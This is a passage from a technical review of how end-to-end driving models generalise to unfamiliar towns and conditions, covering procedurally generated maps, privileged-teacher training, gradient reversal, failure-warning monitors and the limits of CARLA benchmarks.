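Artists need a lot of time to build a town, but an algorithm can assemble a road map from standard pieces in moments. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, introduced a simulator that does this as follows:

1. Pick a type of road block at random, such as a curve, a slip road, a roundabout or a T-junction, and give it random values for properties like curvature and number of lanes.
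2. Rotate the block so that one of its open ends joins an open end of the existing map.
3. Keep the block if it crosses no existing road. Otherwise try another, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, remove the previous block and continue from there.
5. Stop when the map has the required number of blocks.

Li and colleagues used such maps to measure how success on unseen maps depends on the number of training maps. They trained models with two reinforcement-learning algorithms and repeated every experiment with five seeds. Models trained on a single map succeeded far more often on that map than on unseen ones. As the number of training maps grew, success on unseen maps kept rising, and models crashed and drove off the road much less, until they did as well on unseen maps as on training maps. In a separate test with broken-down cars and traffic cones on the road, models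 trained on few maps often collided on new ones, even if they had learned to avoid collisions in training.

The reason is partly statistical. Let G be the distribution of maps that the algorithm generates, and J(π, m) the success rate of model π on map m. Training tries to raise

(1/N) Σ J(π, mᵢ),

the average over the N training maps, while the test measures the average over all maps in G. With N = 1, a model can score well by learning one particular sequence of bends. With many maps, a policy that does well on the first average will usually do well on the second. None of this applies to maps from outside G.

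The same study tested that limit with real road layouts recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Models trained on more generated maps did no better on these roads. But among training sets of 100 maps each, some real and the rest generated, those with a larger share of real maps led to higher success on unseen real ones. *TrafficGen* (2022) later repeated the test with models trained on MetaDrive's generated maps, and describes their success rate on real layouts as "awful".

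These experiments concern road shape and traffic, not appearance. The models received 240 distance measurements, the car's own state and the relative positions of checkpoints about 50 m apart, but no camera images. Leaving out realistic images also lets the simulator run at about 300 steps per second, fast enough to train on so many maps. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020) introduced an earlier simulator that used generated maps for the same purpose.

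Generating maps at random is a form of domain randomisation, in which the experimenter varies the simulator's settings widely during training in the hope that the test conditions will resemble one more variation. Researchers have also randomised lighting, textures and vehicle physics. Image augmentation is a related method that takes less effort. It alters the finished picture instead of the scene, so it can make a street darker or blurrier but can't add a bend or move a shadow.

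### A teacher with privileged information

Chen and colleagues changed the teacher and trained in only one town. They argued that a network copying a driver from camera images has to learn how to see and how to act at the same time, and that both are hard, so they separated the two tasks.

They first trained a teacher network that needs no camera. Its input is an exact overhead map of the 64 by 64 metres around the car, with separate layers for the road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. From this map M, the car's speed v and a turn command c, the teacher predicts a few points w that the car should drive through next. It learned from about four hours of automated driving in Town01 by minimising

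‖w − T(M, v, c)‖₁,

where T is the teacher network and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors. The researchers also rotated each map by up to 5 degrees and shifted it by up to a metre, moving the target points along with it. The teacher thereby learned to return to its lane from positions that the automated driver never got into.

The teacher then trained a student that receives only a camera image I, the speed and the command. The student's target is whatever the teacher would do in the same situation:

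‖P(S(I, v, c)) − T(M, v, c)‖₁,

where S is the student and P converts points in the image into points on the ground.

Unlike recordings, a teacher network can output an action for any situation, so the student can drive, make mistakes and be given the right action for each position it ends up in. The teacher can also output actions for all four commands at once (left, right, straight on, follow the lane), whereas a recording contains only the turn that the driver took.

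Practice at recovering from its own errors could help the student more in a new town, where it misjudges the road more often. Training it to give four different paths for the same image, one for each command, should also weaken shortcuts such as turning left at a certain house, because it must use the command to tell the paths apart. The teacher's map has no textures, so its skill shouldn't depend on how Town01 looks. The student doesn't automatically gain this advantage, because it learns to see only from images of Town01.

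Chen and colleagues tested the ingredients separately, on the navigation task in Town02 with new weather:

| How the camera model learned | Success |
|---|---|
| Directly from the automated driver | 20% |
| From the teacher, on recordings, with one command per image | 16% |
| The same, plus practice on its own drives | 64% |
| From the teacher, on recordings, with all four commands | 96% |
| With all four commands and its own drives | 100% |

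A teacher network made no difference by itself. The gain came from the extra answers it can give, and the four commands contributed more than the practice drives. The 20% for direct training is lower than the 2017 imitation network's 44%, partly because these recordings contained no deliberate steering errors. All five scores come from Town02, so they don't show whether an ingredient narrowed the gap between towns or improved driving everywhere.

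Chen and colleagues also tried having one network draw the overhead map from the camera image and another drive by that map. The car completed 39% of drives in Town01 and 30% in Town02. With more varied training data, the rates rose to 58% and 65%, still far below the student's 100% in both towns. Slightly unfamiliar images led to wrong maps, and the driving network failed when given those maps. Toromanoff and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their image network only in Town01. In new weather, it misidentified sunlight reflected from the road as moving obstacles, so the car braked and never set off again. That model completed only 36% of drives on empty streets in its own training town.

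### When the teacher also fails

Chen and colleagues also tested the teacher and the automated driver on the NoCrash benchmark in the then new release 0.9.6. In dense traffic and the training weather, the success rates were:

| Driver | Town01 | Town02 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driver | 86% | 60% | 26 |
| Teacher, with exact map | 80% | 46% | 34 |
| Student, with camera | 71% | 51% | 20 |

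(Toromanoff and colleagues quote the student's 71% in their own comparison.)

The automated driver follows hand-written rules and was never trained in either town, so its 26-point drop must be because dense traffic is harder in Town02. The student's drop was slightly smaller, at 20 points, so it isn't evidence that the student drove worse because Town02 was new to it, although it would count as a generalisation gap in an ordinary town split.

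On empty streets in new weather, however, the teacher succeeded in every drive in both towns, while the student succeeded in 87% in Town01 and 70% in Town02. The student's vision must have caused these failures, because the teacher could plan a good path in the same places. In the training weather, the student completed 97% of drives in Town01 and 100% in Town02, so the new town caused problems only when the weather was also new.

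### Predicting what the next images will mean

Khanzada and Kwon changed what the model's internal features contain, while keeping the training towns fixed and using no teacher. They start with a world model, a network that learns to predict how the camera image and the reward will change after each action. The part of the system that controls the car then trains on predicted sequences of 15 steps, rather than only on real ones. Delavari and colleagues found that more than 80% of reinforcement-learning studies in CARLA use no such prediction model.

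All versions trained for 500,000 steps, about seven hours of simulated driving, on six routes in Town05 and six in Town06. Training and tests always took place on empty streets at noon in clear weather. Each version's five trained models, one per seed, made 60 drives in each test town, on routes picked at random from a set of six. A drive succeeded if the car came within 2 m of the goal. It failed if the car hit something, left the road for a second, stayed in the wrong lane for three seconds or hardly moved for ten.

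The full method adds two training goals. Both act on 512 numbers that a small extra network computes from the world model's memory. Khanzada and Kwon call these numbers the semantic feature.

The first goal is to predict the meaning of future images. A camera image contains a lot of detail that is irrelevant to driving, and a world model that has to predict every pixel may spend much of its capacity on the brickwork of Town05. OpenCLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions, summarises an image in a way that reflects its content more than its exact colours. The world model therefore rolls its memory forward by h steps, using the actions that the car really took, and predicts the OpenCLIP summary of the image h steps later. The loss is

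L_meaning = average over h = 1, …, 5 of (1 − cos(v̂ₜ₊ₕ, vₜ₊ₕ)),

where v is the true summary, v̂ the prediction and cos the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. Five steps last only a quarter of a second. At the target speed of 5 m/s the car covers 1.25 m in that time, so the future image is nearly the same as the present one. The loss may therefore work mainly by making the model encode the content of the current scene, and less by teaching it to look ahead.

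### Reversing a gradient

The second goal is to make the training town hard to guess from the semantic feature. A small classifier receives the feature and guesses whether it came from Town05 or Town06. Call its error L_town. In normal training, both the classifier (with parameters φ) and the network that produces the feature (with parameters θ) would change so as to reduce this error. Gradient reversal flips the sign for the second one:

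φ ← φ − η ∂L_town/∂φ

θ ← θ + ηγ ∂L_town/∂θ

Here η is the step size and γ is the strength of the reversal. The gradient ∂L_town/∂θ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so training moves the classifier's parameters against the gradient and the feature network's parameters along it.

Suppose a certain kind of lamp post stands only in Town05, and one of the 512 numbers rises whenever one is in view. The classifier learns to predict "Town05" when the number is high. An ordinary gradient would strengthen the number's response to these lamp posts, making the town easier to classify. The reversed gradient weakens the response until the number no longer helps identify the town. The classifier then learns to use another cue, and the reversed gradient weakens that one too. If no cues remain, the classifier's error is the same as that of a coin toss.

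The reversal starts weakly, since early features are too crude to be worth cleaning up. Its strength follows

γ(p) = γ_max (2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1),

where p runs from 0 to 1 during training. It reaches 46% of the maximum after a tenth of the training and 99% by the halfway point.

The method can remove only cues that distinguish Town05 from Town06. If both towns have the same kerbs and Town03 has different ones, the classifier can't use kerbs to tell Town05 and Town06 apart, so the model can go on depending on them. The method can also remove cues the car needs. If one training town has more junctions than the other, features that indicate a junction help the classifier identify the town, so the reversed gradient pushes the model to discard them.

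### Results in Town03 and Town04

| Version | Town03 | Town04 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline world model | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| With image augmentation | 29.5% | 80.0% |
| With reversal on the feature that controls the car | 28.3% | 82.5% |
| With the extra network parts but neither new goal | 10.5% | 54.7% |
| With prediction of meaning only | 12.5% | 53.4% |
| With reversal on the semantic feature only | 0% | 0% |
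| Full method: prediction of meaning and reversal on the semantic feature | 36.6% | 85.6% |

With reversal on the semantic feature alone, the car crept along at about 1 km/h and never reached a destination. An easy way to hide the town is to make the feature the same for every image, but that destroys all other information too. The prediction goal rules this out because a constant feature can't predict the different meanings of different images. This fits the result that the two training goals work only together.

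It doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the semantic feature doesn't steer the car in this version. The damage must have spread through the memory that the semantic feature shares with the controls. The reversal did no such harm when Khanzada and Kwon applied it directly to the feature that controls the car. That feature also has to reproduce camera images and predict rewards, which may have kept it informative.

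It is harder to explain why the version with extra network parts but neither new goal did 21 points better than the baseline in Town04. According to the study's description, those parts receive no training signal in this version and don't influence the controls, so they shouldn't affect the driving. Predicting meaning alone did no better than this version. Until someone finds the cause of this gain, an advantage of 5 or 6 points deserves caution, even if it is consistent across five seeds.

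The results on individual routes are another reason for caution. In Town04, the full method completed 89% of drives on one route where the augmented model always failed, but only 40% on another where the augmented model completed 96%. The two were nearly equal on the other four routes. With six routes per town, a single route can change a town's average completion rate by up to 17 points.

In Town03 the full method has a clearer advantage. The augmented model completed 98% and 74% of drives on two routes and none on the other four, while the full method completed between 23% and 69% on all six. The full method's six percentages average about 43%, but the study reports 36.6% for the town. The random choice of routes would normally account for a difference of only a point or two.

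The full method also drove more slowly, at about 15 km/h in Town04, compared with 21 km/h with augmentation and 26 km/h for the baseline. A slower car has more time to correct its steering, so part of the gain may come from the lower speed.

### Did the experiment isolate road layout?

Unfamiliar scenery was probably a large part of the problem in Khanzada and Kwon's experiment, although they meant their towns to differ only in road layout. Image augmentation adds no new bends or junctions to the training data, yet its gain over the baseline was 77% as large as the full method's in Town03 and 89% as large in Town04.

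Augmentation may have made the model drive better everywhere, including in its training towns. The study reports no success rates for Town05 and Town06, so this can't be ruled out. If augmentation did help everywhere, the baseline's 5.3% in Town03 would partly reflect poor driving in general, and the experiment would not have isolated the effect of layout either.

Layout probably mattered in Town03. All six routes there have the same weather and similar scenery, yet the augmented model mastered one and failed completely on four. Differences in the shape of the routes, or turns that the model could not predict without a turn command, explain this better than unfamiliar colours do.

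### Costs and assumptions

| Approach | What it costs | What it assumes about the new town |
|---|---|---|
| More hand-built towns | Building the towns, and longer training | It resembles at least one of the training towns |
| Generated maps | Writing the generator; realistic images if the model uses a camera | Its roads could have come from the generator |
| Image augmentation | Almost nothing | It differs from the training towns in ways that simple image changes imitate |
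| Teacher with privileged information | Exact simulator data, and a second round of training | The teacher drives well there, and the student can recognise the road |
| Gradient reversal | At least two labelled training towns, and careful tuning | It differs from them in the same ways as they differ from each other |

Training time varies widely. The three-town model of Toromanoff and colleagues drove for 57 simulated days, and the single-town model for 23. Chen and colleagues started from four hours of recordings, although their student then needed further practice. A privileged teacher is much easier to set up in a simulator, which already stores the position of every car, than on real streets, where someone would have to measure those positions.

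Gradient reversal is the easiest of these methods to get wrong. When Khanzada and Kwon added one more loss based on town labels to their full method, the success rate fell from 36.6% to 8.2% in Town03 and from 85.6% to 56.9% in Town04. Image augmentation needs no labels, second town or teacher, so it makes sense to try it first.

We can't tell from the scores which approach is best, because the studies used different towns, tasks and inputs. The approaches can also be combined. Chen and colleagues' student trained on blurred, noisy and recoloured images, so its 100% score in Town02 is partly due to augmentation. Khanzada and Kwon did not test their full method with augmentation, so it isn't known whether the two gains would add up or whether both methods correct the same weakness.

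## Can a model tell that it is somewhere unfamiliar?

Even after the training just described, models often fail in new towns. The best version of Khanzada and Kwon's model failed on 63% of its drives in Town03. A warning system could prevent some of these failures without improving the driving, because a car that detects trouble early can slow down, stop or signal for human help.

A benchmark that counts only completed drives can rank a car lower after a warning system makes it safer. Suppose a model crashes on a share f of its drives and completes the rest. A warning system stops the car in time on a share d of the drives that would have crashed, but also stops it needlessly on a share a of the others. The car now crashes on f(1 − d) of all drives and reaches its goal on (1 − f)(1 − a). With f = 10%, d = 80% and a = 10%, crashes fall from 10% to 2%, but the success rate also falls, from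 90% to 81%.

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three abilities: identifying an unfamiliar situation, recovering from it (still driving safely) and adapting to it through further training. The paper also introduces CARNOVEL, a benchmark of unfamiliar CARLA scenes, to test all three.

### Disagreement between models

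A driving model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with more training data. At a junction, for example, left and right may be equally good until someone chooses a destination. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more data, and it is the kind that indicates unfamiliar surroundings. For example, a model trained in a town without roundabouts is uncertain how to drive round one. According to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a blog post by OATML, the researchers' group at Oxford, a single network that predicts probabilities captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

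Filos and colleagues therefore train several networks and measure how far they disagree. Their method, robust imitative planning, works as follows:

1. Record an expert's driving as pairs of a scene x and the path y that the expert took through it.
2. Train K networks on these recordings. Each starts from different random values and learns from its own random sample of the data.
3. For any scene and any candidate path, network k outputs a likelihood qₖ(y | x), which is high if the expert might well have driven that path.
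4. During a test, start from a random path, combine the K likelihoods into one score, and adjust the path repeatedly to raise the score.
5. Let a standard controller turn the resulting path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Training pushes all K networks towards similar likelihoods on familiar streets. Their likelihoods can differ widely at a roundabout, because the training recordings don't include any.

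The planner looks for the path

y* = argmax over y of ⊕ₖ [log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y)],

where p(G | y) is higher the closer the path ends to the goal G, and ⊕ₖ is the rule that combines the K scores. The worst-case version takes the lowest score, minₖ. The averaging version takes the mean, (1/K) Σₖ. The measure of unfamiliarity is the variance of the log-likelihoods across the networks:

u(y) = Varₖ [log qₖ(y | x)].

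Suppose three networks give these log-likelihoods to two paths that end equally close to the goal:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −1 | −1 | −6 | −2.67 | −6 | 5.56 |
| Path B | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Averaging picks path A, because −2.67 is higher than −3, while the worst-case rule picks path B, because −3 is higher than −6. Network 3 assigns path A a likelihood about 150 times lower than the other two networks do (e⁵ ≈ 148), and the worst-case rule rejects path A because of that one score.

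The rule also affects the warning, because the system checks the variance only for the path it has chosen. With averaging, the car follows path A, whose variance of 5.56 may trigger an alarm. With the worst-case rule, it follows path B and there is no alarm, even though the networks disagree strongly about path A.

The example in OATML's published code library, *OATomobile* (2020), uses four networks and the worst-case rule. The code sample in the blog post swaps the rules. Under the label "worst case", it minimises the smallest of the negative log-likelihoods, so it relies on the most favourable network. There is no evidence that the experiments used this sample.

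Choosing from 64 fixed paths was 20 times faster than adjusting a path step by step. It worked just as well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. The fixed paths came from the expert's driving in training, so few of them probably fit a roundabout.

### The CARNOVEL results

All the models in this comparison learned from recordings of CARLA's autopilot driving in Town01, with no deliberate steering errors added. The CARNOVEL benchmark tests them in 27 scenes: seven with unusually angled turns, eleven in busy streets, four on hills and five at roundabouts. The training drives included no hills, roundabouts or unusually angled turns. On the ladder of shifts, these scenes count as at least a new town, with new types of road. The benchmark groups them by type of road instead of by town. Each model drove every scene ten times, with a different random start each time, and a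 drive succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Model | Unusual turns | Busy streets | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| *Learning by Cheating*, student with camera | 0% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| *Learning by Cheating*, teacher with exact map | 3% | 65% | 5% | 0% |
| Single network with planning | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
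| Several networks, most favourable score | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Several networks, averaging | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| Several networks, worst case | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The last three rows are the most informative to compare because they differ only in how they combine the scores. Planning by the most favourable score was no better overall than using a single network, so extra networks don't help by themselves. At roundabouts, the worst-case rule raised the success rate from 6% to 42%, a gain about three times its standard error. On unusual turns, the worst-case rule succeeded 87% of the time against 74% for a single network, but the standard errors are 14 and 11 points, so this difference is well within the noise.

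The advantage over the first three models is harder to interpret because the planning methods receive a goal location, while conditional imitation learning and *Learning by Cheating* depend on turn commands. A command to turn left is ambiguous at a roundabout. In busy streets, the teacher with the exact map did as well as Filos and colleagues' method, although they conclude that their method consistently outperforms the others in unfamiliar scenes. The busy-street results appear only in the appendix.

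The student from *Learning by Cheating* had completed every drive in Town02 in the original benchmark, but it completed only 8% of drives at roundabouts. Splitting training and testing between Town01 and Town02 can't reveal this weakness, because neither town has a roundabout. (The study's text gives "almost 0%" for both this student and the single planning network, but its table gives 8% and 20%.) The teacher, whose map contains no textures, did worse, completing no drives at roundabouts and 3% on unusual turns. Unfamiliar scenery can't explain the teacher's failures, so the shape of the roads must matter a good deal, perhaps together with the turn commands.

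### Identifying, recovering and adapting

The evidence differs for each of the three abilities in the study's title.

To test identification, the researchers collected 50 scenes that led to a crash for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before the crash, an interval taken from research on drivers' reaction times. The variance between networks was a useful indicator of the coming crash, but a single network's own likelihood was not. The text gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and measuring false alarms also requires drives on which nothing goes wrong.

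The evidence is strongest for recovery, given the success rates above, but recovery is still partial, as even the best version failed on 58% of roundabout drives. The researchers also tested the method on recordings of real driving from Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the worst-case version predicted the driver's path with about 10% less error than a single network. The researchers could not control which scenes were in the training set, so this result does not show how the method copes with unfamiliar places.

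To adapt, the system requests a path from an expert whenever u(y*) exceeds a threshold τ. It then follows the path, stores it and updates the networks with it. The threshold was set on separate validation data to keep the share of missed failures at a chosen level. In the tests, CARLA's autopilot was the expert.

On the scenes where the method had done worst, the success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations. The researchers plot this but don't state in the text how many demonstrations a given gain required. They acknowledge that the method uses demonstrations inefficiently and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new examples gets worse at old ones.

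A score after adaptation isn't comparable with a score in a held-out town, because by then the model has trained on the test scene. The score after adaptation measures how quickly the model learns with help. On a real road, someone would have to be ready to give that help within seconds.

### Images that a network reconstructs badly

Another approach needs less computation and examines only the camera image. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which works with any camera-based driving model because it needs no access to the model's internals. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder learns from ordinary driving, so it rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones, such as heavy rain at night, badly. The reconstruction error is the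 average squared difference between the pixels of the original image and the rebuilt one.

SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The threshold is the error that only a small share ε of normal images should exceed. In one example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15/392 = 0.038. With ε = 1%, the threshold is 0.065. SelfOracle also averages the error over several successive images, so one odd frame doesn't cause an alarm.

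The tests used a different simulator, made by the online school Udacity, with three tracks and three steering networks. The networks had been trained on the same tracks, so the places were familiar. Only the light and weather changed, with nightfall, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

With ε = 5%, the best version of SelfOracle caught 405 of 526 such failures, or 77%. It also raised 1,027 false alarms in the changed conditions, so about 72% of its alarms there were wrong. False alarms occurred in 11.9% of the short driving periods examined in changed conditions and 4.6% of those in normal conditions. With ε = 1%, it caught 56% of failures, and these false-alarm rates fell to 5.2% and 0.2%. The study's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but its results table doesn't support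 that combination.

SelfOracle predicted failures six seconds ahead almost as well as sooner ones. Stocco and Calzana found this surprising and suggested that the altered tracks looked unusual nearly all the time. If so, the error mainly detects bad weather and gives little indication of when a crash is coming.

### Warnings trained on real failures

In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead trained a warning system on driving models' actual failures. The three models they used, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, keep separate sets of internal numbers for nearby road users, the car's own plan and the map. A small probe reads these numbers without changing the driving and estimates whether a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route will follow within two seconds.

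The probe gives each internal element n, such as a nearby car, a risk value ℓₙ, and combines the N values into

τ log [(1/N) Σₙ exp(ℓₙ / τ)],

where τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the largest values dominate. (It has no connection with the threshold τ above.) If one of 30 elements has a risk of 5 and the others 0, the plain average is 0.17 and hardly registers the danger. This formula gives 1.78.

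On unfamiliar test routes, the probes for DriveTransformer scored a randomly chosen moment before a failure higher than a randomly chosen safe moment 83% of the time. A rival method that checks for inconsistent plans did so 72% of the time. The researchers then tested the probes on new routes without changing them or their alarm thresholds. The probes caught 69% to 72% of failures on 220 Bench2Drive routes, depending on the driving model, and 50% to 68% on 20 validation routes from CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0.

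Those 20 routes contained few failures, so the percentages are imprecise. They match 13 of 19, 9 of 18 and 11 of 17, and the 95% interval for 9 of 18 runs from 29% to 71%. The study shows that the warnings carry over to new routes, but it doesn't show how well they work in a new town because it doesn't separate towns familiar to the driving models from unfamiliar ones.

Warnings came about one second before the failure on average, counting missed failures as zero seconds. A car at 30 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 1.2 seconds to stop, so many of these warnings would leave little time to spare.

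When the researchers removed the numbers for the car's plan, the share of DriveTransformer's failures that the probe caught fell from 68% to 41%, at thresholds matched for false alarms. Removing the map made almost no difference. The probe therefore relies mainly on the car's plan, whereas SelfOracle uses the appearance of the surroundings.

### False alarms against missed failures

This trade-off applies to every warning method, because a lower threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured it on recordings of real driving. The paths planned by four driving models could be checked for collisions, but the models never controlled the car. The table shows the results alongside those of SelfOracle and the probe.

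| Warning method | Test conditions | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, ε = 5% | New weather and light | 77% | 11.9% of periods |
| SelfOracle, ε = 1% | New weather and light | 56% | 5.2% of periods |
| Probe of internal numbers | 220 new routes | 69–72% | 2.7–6.4% of frames |
| Probe of internal numbers | 20 Leaderboard routes | 50–68% | 2.8–5.6% of frames |
| Collision-risk monitor, strict | Real recordings | 34–54% | One every 2 minutes |
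| Collision-risk monitor, loose | Real recordings | 71–84% | One every 30 seconds |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each study defines failures and false alarms differently. A false-alarm rate of 5% of frames amounts to about three seconds of alarm in every minute of safe driving. A passenger is unlikely to accept a car that brakes every 30 seconds for no reason. The collision-risk study gives one false alarm per hour as an example of a rate relevant to real use, and says that its 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure it.

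Filtering the alarms over time can reduce false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tested a warning method on 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA. Its filter uses hysteresis, so an alarm starts when the score rises above one level and ends only when the score falls below a lower one. With the filter, the share of frames with a false alarm dropped from 8.29% to 0.98%, or from about two and a half minutes to 18 seconds. Such filters usually delay the warning.

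Accuracy alone can hide the trade-off between catching failures and avoiding false alarms. *Centaur* (2025) used an uncertainty estimate to predict failures of the driving model TransFuser. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased accuracy from 35% to 71%, but the share of failures caught fell from 47% to 7%. Failures were rare in the test data, so a system that almost never raises an alarm is usually right. The low threshold also performed poorly, since an accuracy of 35% implies that the system flagged more than 65% of successful cases, compared with 47% of failures.

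False alarms matter less before a car is on the road, because a wrong forecast in simulation only wastes some computing time. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used forecasts of trouble to find near misses in CARLA and then tested slight variations of those situations. This exposed more than twice as many failures as random testing.

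### When all the networks agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Write the log-likelihood from network k as

log qₖ(y | x) = log q(y | x) + b(x, y) + eₖ(x, y),

where q is the likelihood under the expert's real behaviour, b is an error common to all the networks, and eₖ is the error of network k alone. The first two terms are the same for every network, so the variance across networks is just the variance of eₖ. However large b is, it leaves no trace in the warning.

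The inertia problem reported in 2019, in which a stopped car stays stopped for no good reason, could cause all the networks to make the same error and keep the car waiting at an empty junction. Giving each network its own random sample of the training data doesn't help, because every sample contains the same long waits at red lights.

Filos and colleagues' crash test partly answers this objection, since the variance rose before many of the crashes. Their appendix also shows cases where the system detected the unfamiliar scene but failed to recover, so not every failure comes from false agreement. Counting the crashes that followed low variance would measure how often false agreement occurs.

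A check that doesn't depend on the same training data avoids the problem more directly. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) surveys several, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe motion that a program can apply in any town. The rules need correct information about the surroundings, so they fail if the perception system misses a car. The study's own monitor compares a model's planned path with the model's written description of the manoeuvre. It can catch a model that describes a left turn and plans a right one, but the description and the path may agree if both come from the same misreading of the scene.

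### Unfamiliar but harmless

Most unfamiliar things on a street don't endanger a car. Fresh paint on every house, for example, would be harmless but would still raise SelfOracle's reconstruction error. In tests of SelfOracle, false alarms were more than twice as frequent in changed conditions as in normal ones. Stocco and Calzana attribute this to scenes that looked different but weren't extreme enough to cause a failure.

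*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) found a much larger increase using another warning method and real recordings. The method raised 0.34 false alarms per minute in ordinary city driving and 7.5 per minute on motorway footage from outside its intended domain. The study recorded the motorway footage at a higher sampling rate, which makes alarms more likely, so the true difference may be smaller.

A model can also fail in a familiar place. Saleem and Kim's model often ran red lights in its training town, where a detector of unfamiliar places should not raise an alarm.

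Training the warning on failures, as Liang and colleagues did, addresses both problems most directly, because the probe learns which situations lead to trouble, whether or not they look unusual. However, it needs recorded failures of the specific driving model. It may also miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training data, and these are likely to occur in a new town. A method like SelfOracle needs no recorded failures. Combining the two would cover more cases but would also add their false alarms together.

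### After the alarm

An alarm only helps if the car has something safer to do. Stopping is sensible in a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway, and a car can fail a drive by stopping without cause as well as by crashing. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a checker tests each path the driving model proposes against set safety criteria. If no path passes, a separate recovery policy takes over and plans a way back to safe progress. In some situations, such as the blocked roads in the tests of Gerstenecker and colleagues, the car only needs to wait.

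## Do current benchmarks still test unfamiliar conditions?

The 2017 experiment kept a whole town out of training. Some recent studies still do this, including the one by Khanzada and Kwon, but most of the benchmarks that researchers use to compare their best models don't. Gerstenecker and colleagues published the Fail2Drive benchmark in April 2026 because most CARLA tests reuse the situations that models train on. The blocked roads mentioned above come from Fail2Drive.

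### What each benchmark holds back

The developers of the CARLA Leaderboard keep Town08 and Town09 secret for the competition, so nobody can train in them. Version 2.0 added 39 types of scripted scenario, such as a car cutting in or roadworks blocking a lane, but Gerstenecker and colleagues write on their project page that CARLA "uses the same scenarios for training and testing".

Version 2.0 is also very hard. Its official routes are 7 to 10 km long and full of scenarios, and *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that every entrant at the time scored below 10 out of 100.

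Researchers can also test on public validation routes in Town13. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that TFv6, the paper's version of the TransFuser model, more than doubled earlier scores there. Town13 is unfamiliar only to models trained without it, such as the second version of PlanT 2.0 described earlier.

Two older sets of routes, Town05 and Longest6, test basic skills such as following a lane, turning and obeying traffic lights. The current version of Longest6 has 36 routes of about 2 km in six towns. Teams usually collect their own training data for these tests, so each team determines whether the test towns are new to its model. Klingner and colleagues left Town05 out of training, while Saleem and Kim trained only in Town05.

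TFv6 scored 42.1 on Longest6 v2 in one of Nguyen and colleagues' smaller experiments. The best earlier model scored about 22.5. Nguyen and colleagues claim to have more than doubled that with a larger dataset, which implies a final score above 45. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) calls a score of 36 the state of the art, but its comparison on these routes leaves out TFv6. Neither team tested on the Town05 routes.

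Bench2Drive holds back the least from training. Jia and colleagues divided driving into clips of about 150 m, each with one of 44 types of scenario, 39 of which come from the Leaderboard. The official training data has 10,000 clips from 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather. The test has 220 routes in the same 12 towns, five for each type of scenario, and all of those types also occur in training.

| Benchmark | Test routes | Are the test towns in the training data? | Are the test scenarios in the training data? | High driving score |
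|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 7–10 km each | Not the secret maps | Yes, the same types | Below 10 (2024) |
| Town05 | All in one town | Depends on the team | Basic driving only | – |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 of about 2 km | Depends on the team | Basic driving only | 42.1 |
| Bench2Drive | 220 of about 150 m | Yes, all 12 | Yes, all 44 types | 96.3 |

Scores on Bench2Drive have risen quickly. In 2024, the best model that Jia and colleagues tested had a driving score of 42.9 and completed 30.7% of routes without an infraction. In 2026, Ling and colleagues list driving scores of 96.3 for BridgeDrive and 95.0 for TFv6, close to the 97.0 of a programmed driver that gets information the models don't. UniAD's score also rose, from 37.7 in the 2024 paper to 45.8 in the 2026 list, so some of the overall rise may come from changes in the test or the training.

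### What a model could memorise

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that a model can succeed on reused scenarios through memory instead of robust driving. It could memorise places, such as the streets of Town12, or the standard form of a scenario. Testing on a secret map would reveal only whether the model had memorised places, because a scenario looks much the same wherever it occurs.

CARLA's scenarios are regular enough to make such memory useful. In the standard parked-car scenario, the parked car is always in the same position relative to the lane. Since version 2.0 of the Leaderboard, pedestrians have appeared only where a scenario needs them, so a model could learn to brake whenever it detects one. The standard right-of-way scenario always uses an emergency vehicle.

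Jia and colleagues made memorizing places less useful by adding many locations for each scenario beyond those on the Leaderboard's routes. But more locations don't help if the parked car always stands at the same angle. Such regularities mean that a model could pass from memory, and testers would have to change the scenario to find out whether it does.

### The case for reusing scenarios

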